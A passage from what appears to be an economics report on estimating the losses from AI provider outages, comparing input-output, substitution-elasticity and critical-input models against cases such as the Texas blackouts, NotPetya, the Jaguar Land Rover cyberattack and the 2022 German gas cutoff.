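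In 1958 the economist A. Ghosh proposed a model that runs from suppliers to customers. It assumes that each industry divides its sales among its customers in fixed shares. Those shares are the ones already in A\*. Textbooks usually call the matrix B in this setting, but Sprintson and Oughton (2025), in *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods*, give the same formula for both. With v for the list of value added, and x and v now written as rows,

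x = xA\* + v

x = v(I − A\*)⁻¹

The inoperability model multiplies A\* by a column of numbers, which adds up the effects on each industry from its customers, while the Ghosh model multiplies A\* by a row, which adds up the effects from its suppliers.

If digital services supplies 10 less, its customers in the three industries receive 1, 3 and 2 less in the next round, a total of 6. Those customers then supply less to their own customers.

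| Round | Lost demand passed to suppliers | Lost supply passed to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Initial loss | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Next round | 2.50 | 6.00 |
| Two rounds on | 0.78 | 2.53 |
| Three rounds on | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| All later rounds | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Total | 13.7 | 19.9 |

The supply version roughly triples the loss in business services and multiplies the loss in goods and retail by five.

| Industry | Loss, demand version | Loss, supply version |
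|---|---|---|
| Digital services | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Business services | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Goods and retail | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Total | 13.7 | 19.9 |

The Ghosh model passes losses in the right direction, but its rule for how they affect a customer is hard to believe. Each dollar of missing input removes exactly one dollar of the customer's output, whatever the input is for. If digital services stopped completely, business services would lose 30 of its 200 in the next round and keep producing the other 170 without any software. Oosterhaven (2025), in *On Math versus Econ in Input-Output Models*, calls this unacceptable because it implies "new cars without engines & new factories without labour". If nothing can replace the software, the loss could approach the full 200.

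Some economists doubt that the Ghosh model describes lost production. In 1997, Dietzenbacher reinterpreted it as a model of prices. In his interpretation, quantities stay fixed, and the 19.9 is only the fall in the value of sales when digital firms' wages and profits fall by 10.

### What the totals count

Both models start from an industry's initial loss, which is easily confused with its final loss. In the example, digital services loses 10 initially and 11.4 once effects return to it from other industries. Data from a real outage would more likely show the final loss. If that observed loss is 10, the analyst should divide it by 1.139 before using either model. The totals are then 12.0 and 17.5 instead of 13.7 and 19.9, and the indirect part of the demand version falls from 3.7 to 2.0.

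Both totals also measure gross output, so they double count intermediate inputs. The three industries add 75, 70 and 55 cents of value per dollar of output, so the loss of value added in the demand version is 8.5 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 10, which necessarily equals the drop in spending by final buyers. Reporting the gross output figure of 13.7 as the loss of GDP would overstate that loss by more than a third.

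The same conversion gives 13.8 for the supply version (the Ghosh model), but this contradicts the model's own accounts, in which only digital services loses value added. Business services loses 3.9 of sales but still pays the same wages and profits, because its spending on inputs also falls by 3.9. An analyst who thinks customers lose income when their software fails has to add that assumption to the model.

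### Recovery over time

The static model gives a loss for each day that a failure lasts. Orsi and Santos (2009), in *Estimating Workforce-Related Economic Impact of a Pandemic on the Commonwealth of Virginia*, set out the dynamic version, in which industries recover at different speeds:

q(t + 1) = q(t) + K[A\*q(t) + c\*(t) − q(t)]

q(t) lists each industry's inoperability on day t, and c\*(t) is the final demand lost that day as a share of normal output. K is a matrix with each industry's recovery rate, k, on its diagonal. The bracketed term is the gap between an industry's current inoperability and the level that lost demand alone would cause, and k is the fraction of that gap that closes each day.

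If digital services start at 10% inoperability, final demand falls no further, and every industry has a recovery rate k of 0.5, the economy loses 10 on the day of the failure, then 6.3, 3.9 and 2.5 on the following days, and 27.3 in total by full recovery. When all industries share one rate, the total is always the static result divided by k, here 13.65 ÷ 0.5, so halving the rate doubles the loss.

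Since k is rarely observable, an analyst can choose a recovery period and work backwards. The solution in *Indirect Economic Impact Incurred by Haze Pollution* has an industry's inoperability decaying exponentially:

q(t) = q(0) × e^(−k(1 − a)t)

where a is the share of its output that the industry sells to itself, 10% for digital services. If "recovered" means that 1% of the initial inoperability remains after seven days, k is 0.73 and the total loss is 18.7. If it means that 10% remains, k is 0.37 and the loss is 37.4. So the definition of a single word can double the estimate.

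The exponential curve is also the wrong shape for most AI outages. A power grid comes back district by district after a storm, but a provider's service may stay down until an engineer fixes the fault and then return within minutes. If digital services ran 10% below normal for three days, the direct loss would be 30% of one day's normal output. A curve that starts at 10% and decays exponentially to 0.1% by the end of the third day gives a loss of about 6.5% of a day's output.

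Orsi and Santos faced a similar problem with pandemics, which keep workers at home for weeks. They changed the model so that direct effects could continue during the recovery, which would also suit an AI outage. For a four-week pandemic in Virginia in which 15% of people fall ill, they estimated an average loss of $4.6 billion, or 1.3% of the state's GDP. In the model, industries took 91 days to recover almost completely, 63 of them after the pandemic had ended, but such a long recovery would make little sense after a three-hour outage.

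Orsi and Santos's treatment of missing workers is also useful for AI. They assigned each industry a percentage for its reliance on its workforce, which was 46% for professional services and 4% for real estate. The two industries are about the same size in Virginia, at 11% and 12% of GDP, but multiplying size by reliance gives professional services ten times the exposure. A regulator could do the same with each industry's reliance on a model, which is the product of d and s in the direct loss formula.

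### The critics and the case for the model

Dietzenbacher and Miller (2015), in *Reflections on the Inoperability Input–Output Model*, argue that the model is a straightforward, though potentially very relevant, application of ordinary input-output analysis. *An Inquiry Into The Economic Linkages Between The Swedish Air Transport Sector* (2023) shows algebraically that dividing Leontief's loss of output, (I − A)⁻¹Δc, by normal output gives q. In the three-industry example, both methods give 13.7. The new notation is harmless in itself, but an analyst who adopts it also adopts every assumption Leontief made, and the new name makes those assumptions harder to see.

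Oosterhaven (2017) goes further in *On the limited usability of the inoperability IO model*, arguing that the model captures only some of a disaster's indirect effects, mainly negative ones, and tends to overestimate even those. It leaves out most of the gains, which could be large in an AI outage because rival providers pick up work and customers who leave one shop buy from another. If other digital firms captured half of the 10 that final buyers stopped spending, the total loss in the example would fall from 13.7 to 6.8. Oosterhaven concludes that governments should not use the model to decide which industries to help first.

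In his later lecture, he explains why the underlying Leontief model is poorly suited to shortages. It assumes that firms use inputs in fixed proportions, so they can't replace a missing one, but also that supply is never short. The supply assumption is tolerable in a deep recession, when most firms have idle capacity. At other times, the model overestimates changes in quantity and leaves out changes in price.

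Defenders can reasonably answer that percentages and dollars show different things. In Orsi and Santos' pandemic study, only three industries were among both the ten most inoperable and the ten with the largest dollar losses. An emergency planner who saw only dollars would miss small industries that had almost stopped. An analyst can also report inoperability as a measurement of what happened, without using the model to predict how it spreads.

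Some of the inoperability input-output model's developers have extended it in response to the objection that it traces losses in the wrong direction, from customers to suppliers. *Supply- and Output-Side Extensions to the Inoperability Input-Output Model for Interdependent Infrastructures* builds on Ghosh's work to cover failures of supply. This corrects the direction but introduces the unrealistic assumption that an industry can keep producing without an essential input, such as making cars without engines.

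More elaborate models, in which prices change and buyers substitute one input for another, avoid some of these problems. Orsi and Santos cite the economist Adam Rose's view that such models extend input-output analysis rather than replace it. They also note that their results are close to a Congressional Budget Office estimate for a pandemic. This is weak support because both forecasts could be wrong, and Orsi and Santos acknowledge that there are too few past cases to verify theirs.

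### How the models compare on real blackouts

Blackouts are a better test than pandemics because electricity, like AI, is an input that many industries use at once. Sprintson and Oughton applied several input-output models to the US blackouts that followed Hurricane Ian in 2022, the Texas winter storms in 2021 and Tropical Storm Isaias in 2020. They measured the initial shock in three ways, using the number of households without power, the amount of electricity not delivered, and satellite images of lights at night.

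For Texas, the initial shock ranged from $67 million to $192 million depending on the data. The estimated indirect loss inside the United States was $45 million to $130 million with the inoperability model, and $118 million to $340 million with a combination of the Leontief and Ghosh models, which adds suppliers' losses to customers' losses.

The loss per dollar of shock depended little on the event itself. In all nine combinations of blackout and data source, the inoperability model produced about 68 cents of indirect loss per dollar of shock, and the combined model about $1.77. A third model, in which a missing input stops a matching share of all output, produced about $87.50. Choosing between these models in effect means choosing a multiplier, and the largest is almost 130 times the smallest.

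Sprintson and Oughton also found that the dollar totals vary more than the pattern of links between industries. Some of that stability is built into the models, so it doesn't show that they correctly identify which industries lose most. When the whole shock starts in one industry, a linear model always divides the loss among industries in the same proportions, so better data on the size of the shock cannot change the ranking. If the model leaves out customers' losses, the ranking will be wrong even though it is stable.

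Two uses of the inoperability model can give very different estimates. Sprintson and Oughton cite Bhattacharyya and Hastak's estimate of $664 million for the Texas blackouts, which is five to fifteen times their own result from the same kind of model. They also describe Anderson and colleagues' study of the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, which was closer in length to an AI outage. That study assumed inoperabilities of 26%, 20% and 7% on three successive days and used a method similar to Ghosh's to include effects on customers. It estimated a loss of up to $6.53 billion, about three times the $2.12 billion caused directly by the loss of power.

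An input-output model that covers everyone affected probably overestimates losses, because its fixed table doesn't allow for firms drawing on stocks, substituting inputs or catching up later. Studies that Sprintson and Oughton review found overestimates of up to 41%, and one found totals nearly 70% higher than those from models with finer time steps. Another review they cite concludes that input-output models usually give an upper bound and work better for outages of several days.

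### Six cyber scenarios

Eling, Elvedi and Falco (2023), in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risk Scenarios*, used the dynamic inoperability model to estimate losses from six widely discussed cyber disasters on a comparable basis. Earlier industry studies had used methods too different for their totals to be compared. Eling gives the losses for the United States in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*.

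| Scenario | Estimated US loss | Assumed disruption or recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion of industrial control systems | $11.6–34.8 billion | partial shutdown of critical operations |
| Cloud provider failure | $0.54–1.26 billion | prolonged outage, but fairly quick recovery |
| Attack on hospitals and the health sector | $6.2–62.1 billion | two to three weeks to recover |
| Compromise of city services | $23.3 billion | emergency response and utility billing disabled |
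| Telecommunications impairment | $1.5 billion | about a week to recover |
| Failure across several critical sectors | $24.2–47.1 billion | coordinated attack on energy, manufacturing, finance and others |

The cloud scenario, in which an outage at a major provider disrupts thousands of businesses, is the closest to an AI outage. Eling attributes the low figure to fast recovery, but warns that growing reliance on the cloud makes the potential disruption high.

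The tenfold range for hospitals comes from uncertainty about the recovery time and the initial inoperability. Under the dynamic equation, if each is uncertain by a factor of a little over three, the loss is uncertain by a factor of ten. The top of the cloud range is only 2.3 times the bottom, but this narrower range reflects the assumptions used and is not evidence that cloud failures are better understood. The original paper's abstract gives an overall range of $0.7 billion to $35 billion for the six scenarios, so the bounds have also differed between publications.

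The cloud loss is very small relative to the economy. Eling puts $62 billion at 0.3% of US GDP, which implies a GDP of roughly $57 billion a day. At that rate, the cloud failure would cost 1% to 2% of one day's GDP, and a telecommunications failure that takes a week to repair would cost less than 3% of one day's GDP.

These figures may be low partly because the standard dynamic model passes on lost demand rather than lost supply. Eling compares industries to connected water pipes, in which damage to one reduces the flow to the rest, and gives the example of a telecommunications failure that spreads to shops, payments and health care. Those businesses lose supply, but the model would pass the losses to the telecommunications companies' suppliers instead. It would include customers' losses only if the analyst entered them at the start, as part of the initial inoperability. A regulator therefore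 should not scale the $0.54–1.26 billion up or down to get a figure for an AI provider. Other groups' estimates for a cloud failure are also very different from this range.

### No industry for model access

National tables have no row for access to AI models. A provider's sales fall within a much larger industry that also includes software firms, data centres or telecommunications companies. Even electricity can lack its own row, as in Sprintson and Oughton's table, which combined it with gas and water. That table's data came from 2017, before anyone sold access to a large language model on any scale.

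A provider's customers may differ greatly from its industry's customers. Suppose model access makes up 2 of the 100 units of output that digital services produces. If it sells in the same pattern as the rest of the industry, the total loss from an outage is 4.0 in the Ghosh model. If it sells only to other digital firms, which build it into their products, the total rises to 6.0 because the loss passes through an extra step before it spreads. Most hidden dependence is of this second kind, and the published table would not show it.

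A better approach is to leave the provider out of the table and enter the direct losses in the industries where they occur. Surveys and supplier records might show that an outage directly costs digital services 2, business services 5, and goods and retail 3. The initial loss is again 10, but the total is now 15.0 when lost demand passes to suppliers and 16.7 when lost supply passes to customers. The two totals differ by 1.7 instead of 6.3. It also avoids counting customers' losses twice, once as direct losses and again when the Ghosh model passes the provider's failure to them.

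### Annual tables and short outages

An input-output table usually covers a year, so an analyst who applies it to a three-hour outage has to assume that every hour of the year is alike. An industry that produces $100 million a year makes about $11,400 an hour if its work is spread over every hour of the year. If its staff do all the work in 2,000 hours, it makes $50,000 in each of those hours. An outage on a weekday morning could therefore cost more than four times the estimate based on every hour of the year, while one at night could cost almost nothing.

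Each round of lost sales also takes time. A software company that is down for three hours doesn't drop its accountant, so the accountant doesn't buy less paper. If service returned after only one round in the three-industry example, the totals would be 12.5 and 16.0 instead of 13.7 and 19.9. On the demand side, even one round is doubtful in such a short outage, because most business purchases are set by contracts or weekly orders.

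Researchers have tried to build time into the tables, but the data are too coarse. *Assessing the Lagged Regional Economic Output Gaps* describes a sequential model that follows production from one period to the next. When Okuyama and colleagues used this model to study natural hazards in Japan, they worked with hypothetical quarterly data, and hourly figures would need even more guesswork.

### From industries to single firms

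An industry's row is an average over firms that may differ widely. In the three-industry example, business services buys 30 from digital services. Suppose half of its firms, with a combined output of 100, buy all 30 and the other half buy none. A shortfall of 3 then affects only the first group. If those firms sell only to final buyers, they pass none of the shortfall on to other businesses. If they make all 90 of the industry's sales to businesses, they pass on 2.7. The industry table gives 1.35 in both cases.

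In *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks*, Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2024) modelled a shock like the early COVID-19 pandemic on a nearly complete map of Hungary's economy, with 243,399 firms and 1,104,141 links between suppliers and buyers. Repeating the analysis with the same firms grouped into industries produced errors of up to 37% in the estimated loss. The errors could be larger for an AI outage, because firms in the same industry may use different AI providers or none, and the Hungarian data show who buys from whom but not which AI model a product uses.

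In *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts*, Welburn and Strong (2021) extended input-output analysis from industries to single firms to study cyber incidents. They distinguish cascading, common-cause and independent failures. Their numerical model covers cascading failures and estimates the loss to the whole economy from an incident at one firm. They compared its results with a case in which the damage was known.

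Welburn explains the method in *Systemic cyber risks*, a talk on this research and a companion study. The researchers estimated the links between US companies, then gave one company a sudden loss equal to 1% of its revenue. They traced the loss up to that company's suppliers and their suppliers, and down to its customers and their customers. They repeated this for the 1,000 largest firms and ranked the firms by the damage to GDP. Welburn calls the firms near the top "too interconnected to fail". These included Apple, Comcast and AT&T, with Amazon first.

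Following a loss in both directions clearly improves on the standard inoperability model. But a shock of 1% of revenue is a poor test for an AI provider, because the provider's revenue can be far smaller than the output that depends on its services. A small provider whose model runs inside thousands of order systems would rank low on this test, as the hypothetical provider D did on market share. Amazon's position also reflects its retail business as well as its cloud business.

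Like other methods in this field, the firm-level method has incomplete data on which firms use which AI models. *The Global Economy at the Firm-Level* (Welburn, Strong and colleagues, 2023) builds a worldwide version from records of customers and suppliers and uses statistical inference to fill in the missing links. Inference works reasonably well when similar firms buy similar things, as most steelmakers buy iron ore. A firm's AI model is harder to infer, because two help-desk companies of the same size in the same city can use different models, and either can switch next month without changing any other supplier.

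## When a cheap input stops expensive output

Firms pay AI providers far less than the value of the work they do with the models. If that work stops in an outage, the provider's lost sales are a tiny part of the damage. If people can do the work another way, an estimate that assumes everything stops will overstate the damage just as badly. Economists have had the same argument about oil, electricity and gas, and their methods give estimates for both extremes.

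### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, in an efficient economy, a small fall in one supplier's productivity lowers GDP in proportion to that supplier's sales:

Fall in GDP (%) ≈ (supplier's sales ÷ GDP) × fall in the supplier's productivity (%)

Suppose AI providers together earn $100 billion a year, and an outage stops all of them for a day. GDP cancels out of the calculation, leaving a loss of one day's sales, $100 billion ÷ 365, or about $0.27 billion. Even if every customer were American, that would be about a third of a percent of one day's US GDP.

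The theorem holds because firms keep adding model access until another dollar of it brings in only about a dollar of extra output, so losing that last dollar's worth costs about a dollar. The theorem counts sales to other businesses in full, which accounts for effects further down the supply chain, so the analyst doesn't need an input-output table for a small enough shock.

But an outage stops all of a firm's uses of the model, including those it values most. The bicycle shop in the earlier example pays $1,000 a day for software and other services. If $20 of that reaches the AI provider, Hulten's rule puts the cost of a lost day at $20. The shop lost $3,000 of value added before recapture, 150 times as much.

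### How easily buyers can replace the input

The size of this gap depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change. At an elasticity of 0, firms use inputs in fixed proportions, as Leontief assumed. At 0.05, doubling an input's relative price reduces its use relative to other inputs by only about 3%. At 1, firms cut back just enough to keep the input's share of their spending constant.

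Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, use a standard production formula to show how much this matters. With output and supply measured as fractions of normal, it simplifies to:

Output = [α × g^(1 − 1/σ) + 1 − α]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity, α the input's normal share of costs and g the fraction of its normal supply that remains. Output approaches g as σ approaches 0, and g^α as σ approaches 1. The three economists set α at 1%, roughly the share of natural gas in German spending, and calculated the effect of losing 20% of the gas. The other rows below apply the same formula to smaller and larger shortages.

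| Supply lost | Output lost at σ = 0 | At σ = 0.05 | At σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 36% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% | 2.3% |

A very small amount of flexibility in replacing an input cuts the loss from a 20% shortage by almost a factor of ten, but hardly helps with a 90% shortage. The input's price is a guide to the damage from losing it only if the input can be partly replaced. If its share of costs is 2% instead of 1%, the loss from a 20% shortage rises from 2.7% to 4.5% at an elasticity of 0.05, but remains 20% at an elasticity of 0.

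The table also assumes that the remaining supply goes where it is most useful. Gas can flow from one factory to another, but in an AI outage, one provider's customers may lose all their access while everyone else keeps theirs. If a fifth of firms lose an input they can't work without and the rest lose none, output falls by 20%, not 2.7%, because the unaffected firms can't pass their spare access to the others within the hour.

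### Baqaee and Farhi's correction

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extended Hulten's theorem to larger shocks by adding a second term. For an input with supply m and a share λ of total spending, the corrected rule is approximately:

Change in log GDP ≈ λ × (change in log m) + ½ × (change in λ) × (change in log m)

The first term comes from Hulten's theorem, and the second depends on how the input's share of spending changes during the shortage. If buyers badly need what is left, they bid up its price and the share rises.

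Moll and his co-authors consider a case in which Germany loses 30% of its gas imports and the share of gas in national spending quadruples from 1.2% to 4.8%. The logarithm of 0.7 is −0.357, so the first term gives a loss of 0.43% and the second adds 0.64%, for a total of about 1%. Hulten's rule alone would leave out more than half of that loss. Baqaee and Farhi found that allowing for such effects almost tripled the estimated damage to world output from the oil shocks of the 1970s.

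The second term can also reduce the loss. EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* contrasts electricity with the retailer Walmart. Electricity's share of sales should rise sharply after a bad shock, while Walmart's falls because shoppers go elsewhere. A single AI provider resembles Walmart if its customers can move to a rival, but if all the large providers failed together, model access would be more like electricity.

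An analyst can't easily use the correction during an outage, because AI providers sell at list prices and a provider that is down makes few new sales. Its share of spending may fall even when customers would pay ten times the normal price for an hour's access. The formula also fails for a complete stop, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A regulator could instead ask firms what they would have paid to keep access during a recent outage, though few will have calculated this.

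### Every industry falls 10%

The three-industry economy from the input-output calculations, with outputs of 100, 200 and 400, shows how large losses can be in the rigid case. All three industries buy digital services. If the output of digital services falls by 10% and customers can neither replace the missing services nor draw on stocks, each industry can make only 90% of its normal output. The losses are 10, 20 and 40, or 70 in total.

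The table sets this beside the two milder rules, with the final fall in digital services fixed at 10% in each case.

| Rule | Fall in business services | Fall in goods and retail | Total output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost demand passes to suppliers | 0.6% | 0.2% | 12.0 |
| Lost supply passes to customers | 1.7% | 1.0% | 17.5 |
| Total bottleneck | 10% | 10% | 70 |

The bottleneck reduces value added by 43.5, a tenth of the economy's GDP of 435. Hulten's rule gives a loss of 10, or 2.3% of GDP, because digital services' sales are 23% of GDP and the rule counts 10% of those sales as lost.

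The bottleneck rule gives a larger multiplier when the failing industry is smaller. Digital services makes a seventh of all output, so the total loss is seven times its own loss. If an industry with 1% of output were a total bottleneck, the total loss would be a hundred times its own. This is why the most rigid model that Sprintson and Oughton applied to blackouts gave about $87.50 of indirect loss per dollar of shock. For an AI provider with tiny sales, the same rule would give a very large multiplier even if its customers could work without it.

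Data from customers' industries would help choose between the rules. Suppose hourly retail sales normally differ by about 2% from one Tuesday to the next. A 10% fall during an outage would stand out, so a single outage without one could be enough to reject the total bottleneck. Telling a 1.0% fall from a 0.2% fall would take about 25 comparable outages, because averaging over 25 reduces the noise to 0.4 percentage points. A regulator could learn more from the firms' records of whether orders stopped, whether staff had other work and how long prepared material lasted.

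### Rating which inputs are critical

Most industries depend on a few essential inputs and can do without many of the others. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) builds this distinction into a model of the UK economy during the first COVID-19 lockdown. It gives the example of a steelworks that buys iron, energy and restaurant meals. Under Leontief's assumption that inputs are used in fixed proportions, closing the restaurants stops steel production, while under common flexible assumptions the steelworks can replace iron with meals.

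The researchers asked 30 industry analysts whether an industry could continue production without each input for two months. The analysts scored each input 1 if it was critical, 0 if it was not and 0.5 if it was in between. In an earlier version of the study, *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (2020), the analysts rated 477 industry-input pairs as critical and 2,338 as non-critical. The rigid model would have treated every input an industry buys as critical.

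Each simulated day, industries order inputs, produce what their workers, stocks and orders allow, and share out their output among customers if there isn't enough. The scores determine how a shortage limits production:

- If a critical input falls to 60% of what the industry needs, output can't exceed 60% of normal.
- If an input scored 0.5 falls to 60%, output can't exceed 80%, halfway between 60% and full production.
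- A non-critical input never limits output.

The shortage begins only when stocks run out, so a factory with ten days of iron can keep running for ten days after deliveries stop. Many AI services have no stock, because nobody can store answers to questions that customers haven't asked yet.

Pichler and colleagues forecast in May 2020 that UK GDP would be 21.5% lower in the second quarter of the year than in the last quarter of 2019. The official estimate of the fall was 22.1%. They later tested five versions of the production rules, from completely rigid to completely flexible, against six assumptions about how many people could not work. The rigid version combined with the two most severe assumptions predicted a fall of about 50%.

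In the same test, with the mildest assumption about missing workers, the rigid version predicted a fall 4 to 6 percentage points too large, while the other four versions predicted falls 8 to 12 points too small. So a rigid model can come closest to the total because it exaggerates the spread of a shock that the analyst has set too low. An estimate of AI losses could go wrong in the same way if it missed most hidden dependence but used a large multiplier that made up for it. Checking the results industry by industry helps to expose such errors. Even the version that Pichler and colleagues preferred was off by about 12 points for the average industry. It put car production at 63% of normal, when it was actually a little over 20%.

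Ratings can also make total output depend heavily on a small industry. The researchers cut output by 80% in only the repair and installation industry, which is less than half a percent of the UK economy. A month later, total output in the model had fallen by about half. The same cut to "other services", which make up 3% of the economy, lowered total output by 6%. The first result is hard to believe as a forecast. Many factories would fail after two months without repairs, the period the analysts were asked about, but most machines don't break in the first few weeks.

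### A rating for AI services

A regulator could use the same method for AI with shorter periods. Two months is far too long a period for an outage that may last an afternoon, so the raters should score the loss of a service for an hour, a day and a week. They should also score particular services, because a bank may depend completely on a model that screens payments and hardly at all on one that drafts its newsletters. These scores are invented to show how such a rating might look:

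| AI service and user | One hour | One day | One week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening card payments at a bank | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Taking orders at an online shop | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Writing new code at a software company | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The scores don't have to rise as an outage gets longer. The bank might approve small payments unchecked for an hour, reach its limit for fraud within a day and have an older screening system working again by the end of the week. The software company can sell its existing product for days without writing new code. The shop's score of 0.5 for a day matches the example in which half its customers used the ordinary order form.

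Rating 55 industries against ten AI services over three periods would take 1,650 scores. That is much cheaper than questioning thousands of firms, but a three-point scale is crude. A regulator should keep the detailed questionnaire for the largest users and use ratings for the rest. At least two people should score each pairing of industry and service independently, since their disagreements show which scores need checking. They should also score the loss of one provider separately from the loss of all providers, because users can switch to another provider's model only in the first case.

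A single score can change the total loss a great deal. In the three-industry example, suppose that business services depends half-critically on digital services, and that goods and retail can do without digital services. When digital services falls by 10%, business services falls by 5%, and each loses 10, for a total of 20. If raters instead score business services as critical to goods and retail, then goods and retail also falls by 5% and loses 20. The total doubles to 40, although no score for digital services has changed.

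### Disasters, NotPetya and Jaguar Land Rover

These models can be checked against real supply failures. Barrot and Sauvagnat, in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, used natural disasters in the United States, which hit some suppliers and not others for reasons unrelated to their customers. They identified supplier-customer links from listed firms' own reports. A disaster at one supplier reduced its customers' sales growth by about 2 to 3 percentage points, a large effect for a single supplier. The customers' other suppliers also lost sales, even though the disaster had not hit them.

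The losses were largest when the supplier made a specific input, meaning one the customer could not easily buy elsewhere. For a company that has spent months tuning its help desk to one model's behaviour, access to that model is closer to a specific input than to a standard product, even though many providers accept requests in similar formats. In their summary for VoxEU, the two economists suggest that their results plausibly extend to other shocks to single firms, such as strikes. An AI outage differs from these shocks because it can hit a customer's alternative suppliers at the same time.

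Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2021), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, studied the March 2011 earthquake in north-eastern Japan. They used records of which Japanese firms bought from each other to compare firms with and without trading partners in the disaster area. Growth slowed at the customers and suppliers of the firms that were hit, and at firms further along the chain. The economists estimated that the disaster and its aftermath reduced Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points over the following year, equivalent to losing a little under two days of national output.

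The NotPetya attack of June 2017 is closer to an AI outage because it began in software. The malware spread from a Ukrainian accounting program into the systems of several multinational companies. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) compared the infected companies' customers with similar firms whose suppliers had escaped. Including the customers' lost profits made the total about four times as large, and customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. The affected customers drew on cash reserves and bank credit lines to get through, according to *Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers* (Chang, Dice and colleagues, 2025).

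That fourfold figure from NotPetya measures profits, which fall faster than output when wages stay the same, as they did at the bicycle shop. An analyst who multiplied the output lost in an AI outage by four would probably overstate the loss.

In the 2025 cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover, losses spread the other way, from a customer to its suppliers. The company's British factories, which normally make about 1,000 cars a day, stopped for more than a month. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit funded by the insurance industry, estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations (Hallam, 2025, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*). Some small suppliers relied on the carmaker for almost all their cash. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to the company, mainly to help the suppliers.

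If the factories lost 25 working days, the estimate comes to about £76,000 per car not built. That is in the range of what the company's cars sell for, so the estimate seems to include little loss beyond the value of the cars. Thousands of organisations can suffer losses without adding much to the total, because the price of a car already includes its suppliers' sales.

This case supports the demand version of the input-output model, but only for a stoppage long enough for orders to stop coming in. None of the four studies covers a failure that ended the same day, and in each the initial damage hit particular firms or places rather than a service that everyone used at once.

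### The dispute over German gas

Germany in 2022 is the best recent test of rigid against flexible models because natural gas was a shared input. Before Russia invaded Ukraine that February, Germany bought about 55% of its gas from Russia. In March, Moll, Schularick and several other economists estimated that losing all Russian gas would reduce output by 1% to 3% in the first year. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations estimated a loss of 6% to 12%. The head of the chemicals company BASF warned that a cutoff could destroy the whole economy.

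The pessimists expected the gas shortage to spread through the supply chain. Glassmakers would make less glass, so there would be fewer bottles, less medicine and eventually less hospital care. If every step needed its inputs in fixed proportions, a 20% shortage of gas would cut each product in the chain by 20%.

Russia reduced supplies from June and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. In *The Power of Substitution*, Moll and colleagues compared the period from July 2022 to March 2023 with the same months in the three years before. The lost Russian gas equalled 41% of normal consumption. Extra imports from other countries added 33 points and lower use saved 20, while about 10 points went into storage. Industry used 26% less gas and households 17% less.

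| Measure | Rigid prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | down about 26%, in line with gas use | down only slightly overall |
| GDP | 6–12% below the level without a cutoff | up almost 2% in 2022, down 0.4% in the last quarter, then flat |

Production fell by close to 20% in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, paper and metals. These industries make up 16.4% of German industrial production, so this lowered the total by only about 3%. Other industries kept going, partly because they could import products that take a lot of gas to make. For example, a factory that needed ammonia could buy it from abroad instead of from a German plant that needed gas to make it.

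The comparison is imperfect because the forecasts measure losses against what would have happened without the cutoff, which nobody observed, and because Moll and his co-authors were evaluating their own forecast. But a loss of 12% would mean that Germany would otherwise have grown by about 12%, which nobody believes. The better criticism is that GDP misses some of the harm. Energy became so expensive that German real wages fell more in 2022 than in any other year since 1950.

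The result is a strong reason to doubt a model in which all production stops when one input is missing. It is weaker evidence about the effects of losing that input completely, because imports had limited the fall in use to 20% despite a 41% shortage. In the earlier table, with an elasticity of 0.05, a 20% shortage reduces output by 2.7%, but a 50% shortage reduces it by 36%. Customers of a single failed provider who have no alternative lose all their access.

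### Why months say little about hours

Firms need time to replace one input with another. Moll and colleagues give the example of a glass furnace that could not be switched from gas to oil overnight, but that a firm did convert when it had longer. They argue that Germany could have survived an immediate cutoff of Russian gas in March 2022, with its storage about 25% full at the end of the next winter instead of 65%. But even an immediate cutoff would have given industry all summer to prepare, because heating demand was about to fall.

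German firms also responded to rising gas prices. Those that could most easily do without gas bought less, which left more for the others. An AI outage comes without warning and doesn't raise prices. A software company can't get access by paying more, because the model isn't running.

An economy is usually more flexible than the firms in it, because customers can switch to a firm that is still operating. A customer of a shop whose AI assistant is down may order the same part from another shop within minutes, which can be faster than any substitution within the first shop. Switching shops doesn't help when both depend on the same AI provider.

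Suppose a firm with an eight-hour day has enough prepared work to maintain full output for the first two hours of an outage. It then loses half its output until the end of the third day. By the fourth day it has moved most of the work elsewhere and loses only 5%.

| Length of outage | Average output lost |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | 17% |
| 1 working day | 38% |
| 1 working week | 30% |
| 12 working weeks | 7% |

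An economist with quarterly data would see only the 7%, which is too low for a one-day outage by a factor of more than five. The 38% from a one-day exercise would be too high for a whole quarter by the same factor. Critical-input scores for an hour, a day and a week would show this rise and fall for each industry, but recent provider-wide failures have mostly ended within hours. We can still only guess when firms begin to adapt faster than their prepared work runs out.

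## Modelling the spread as failures in a network

Linear input-output models spread a loss in fixed proportions, so doubling the shock doubles the loss. In some network models, however, a shock slightly larger than one the system survives brings down everything. These models suit power grids and some overload problems well, but most firms' dependence on an AI provider lacks the two-way links that produce a sudden collapse.

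### The giant component

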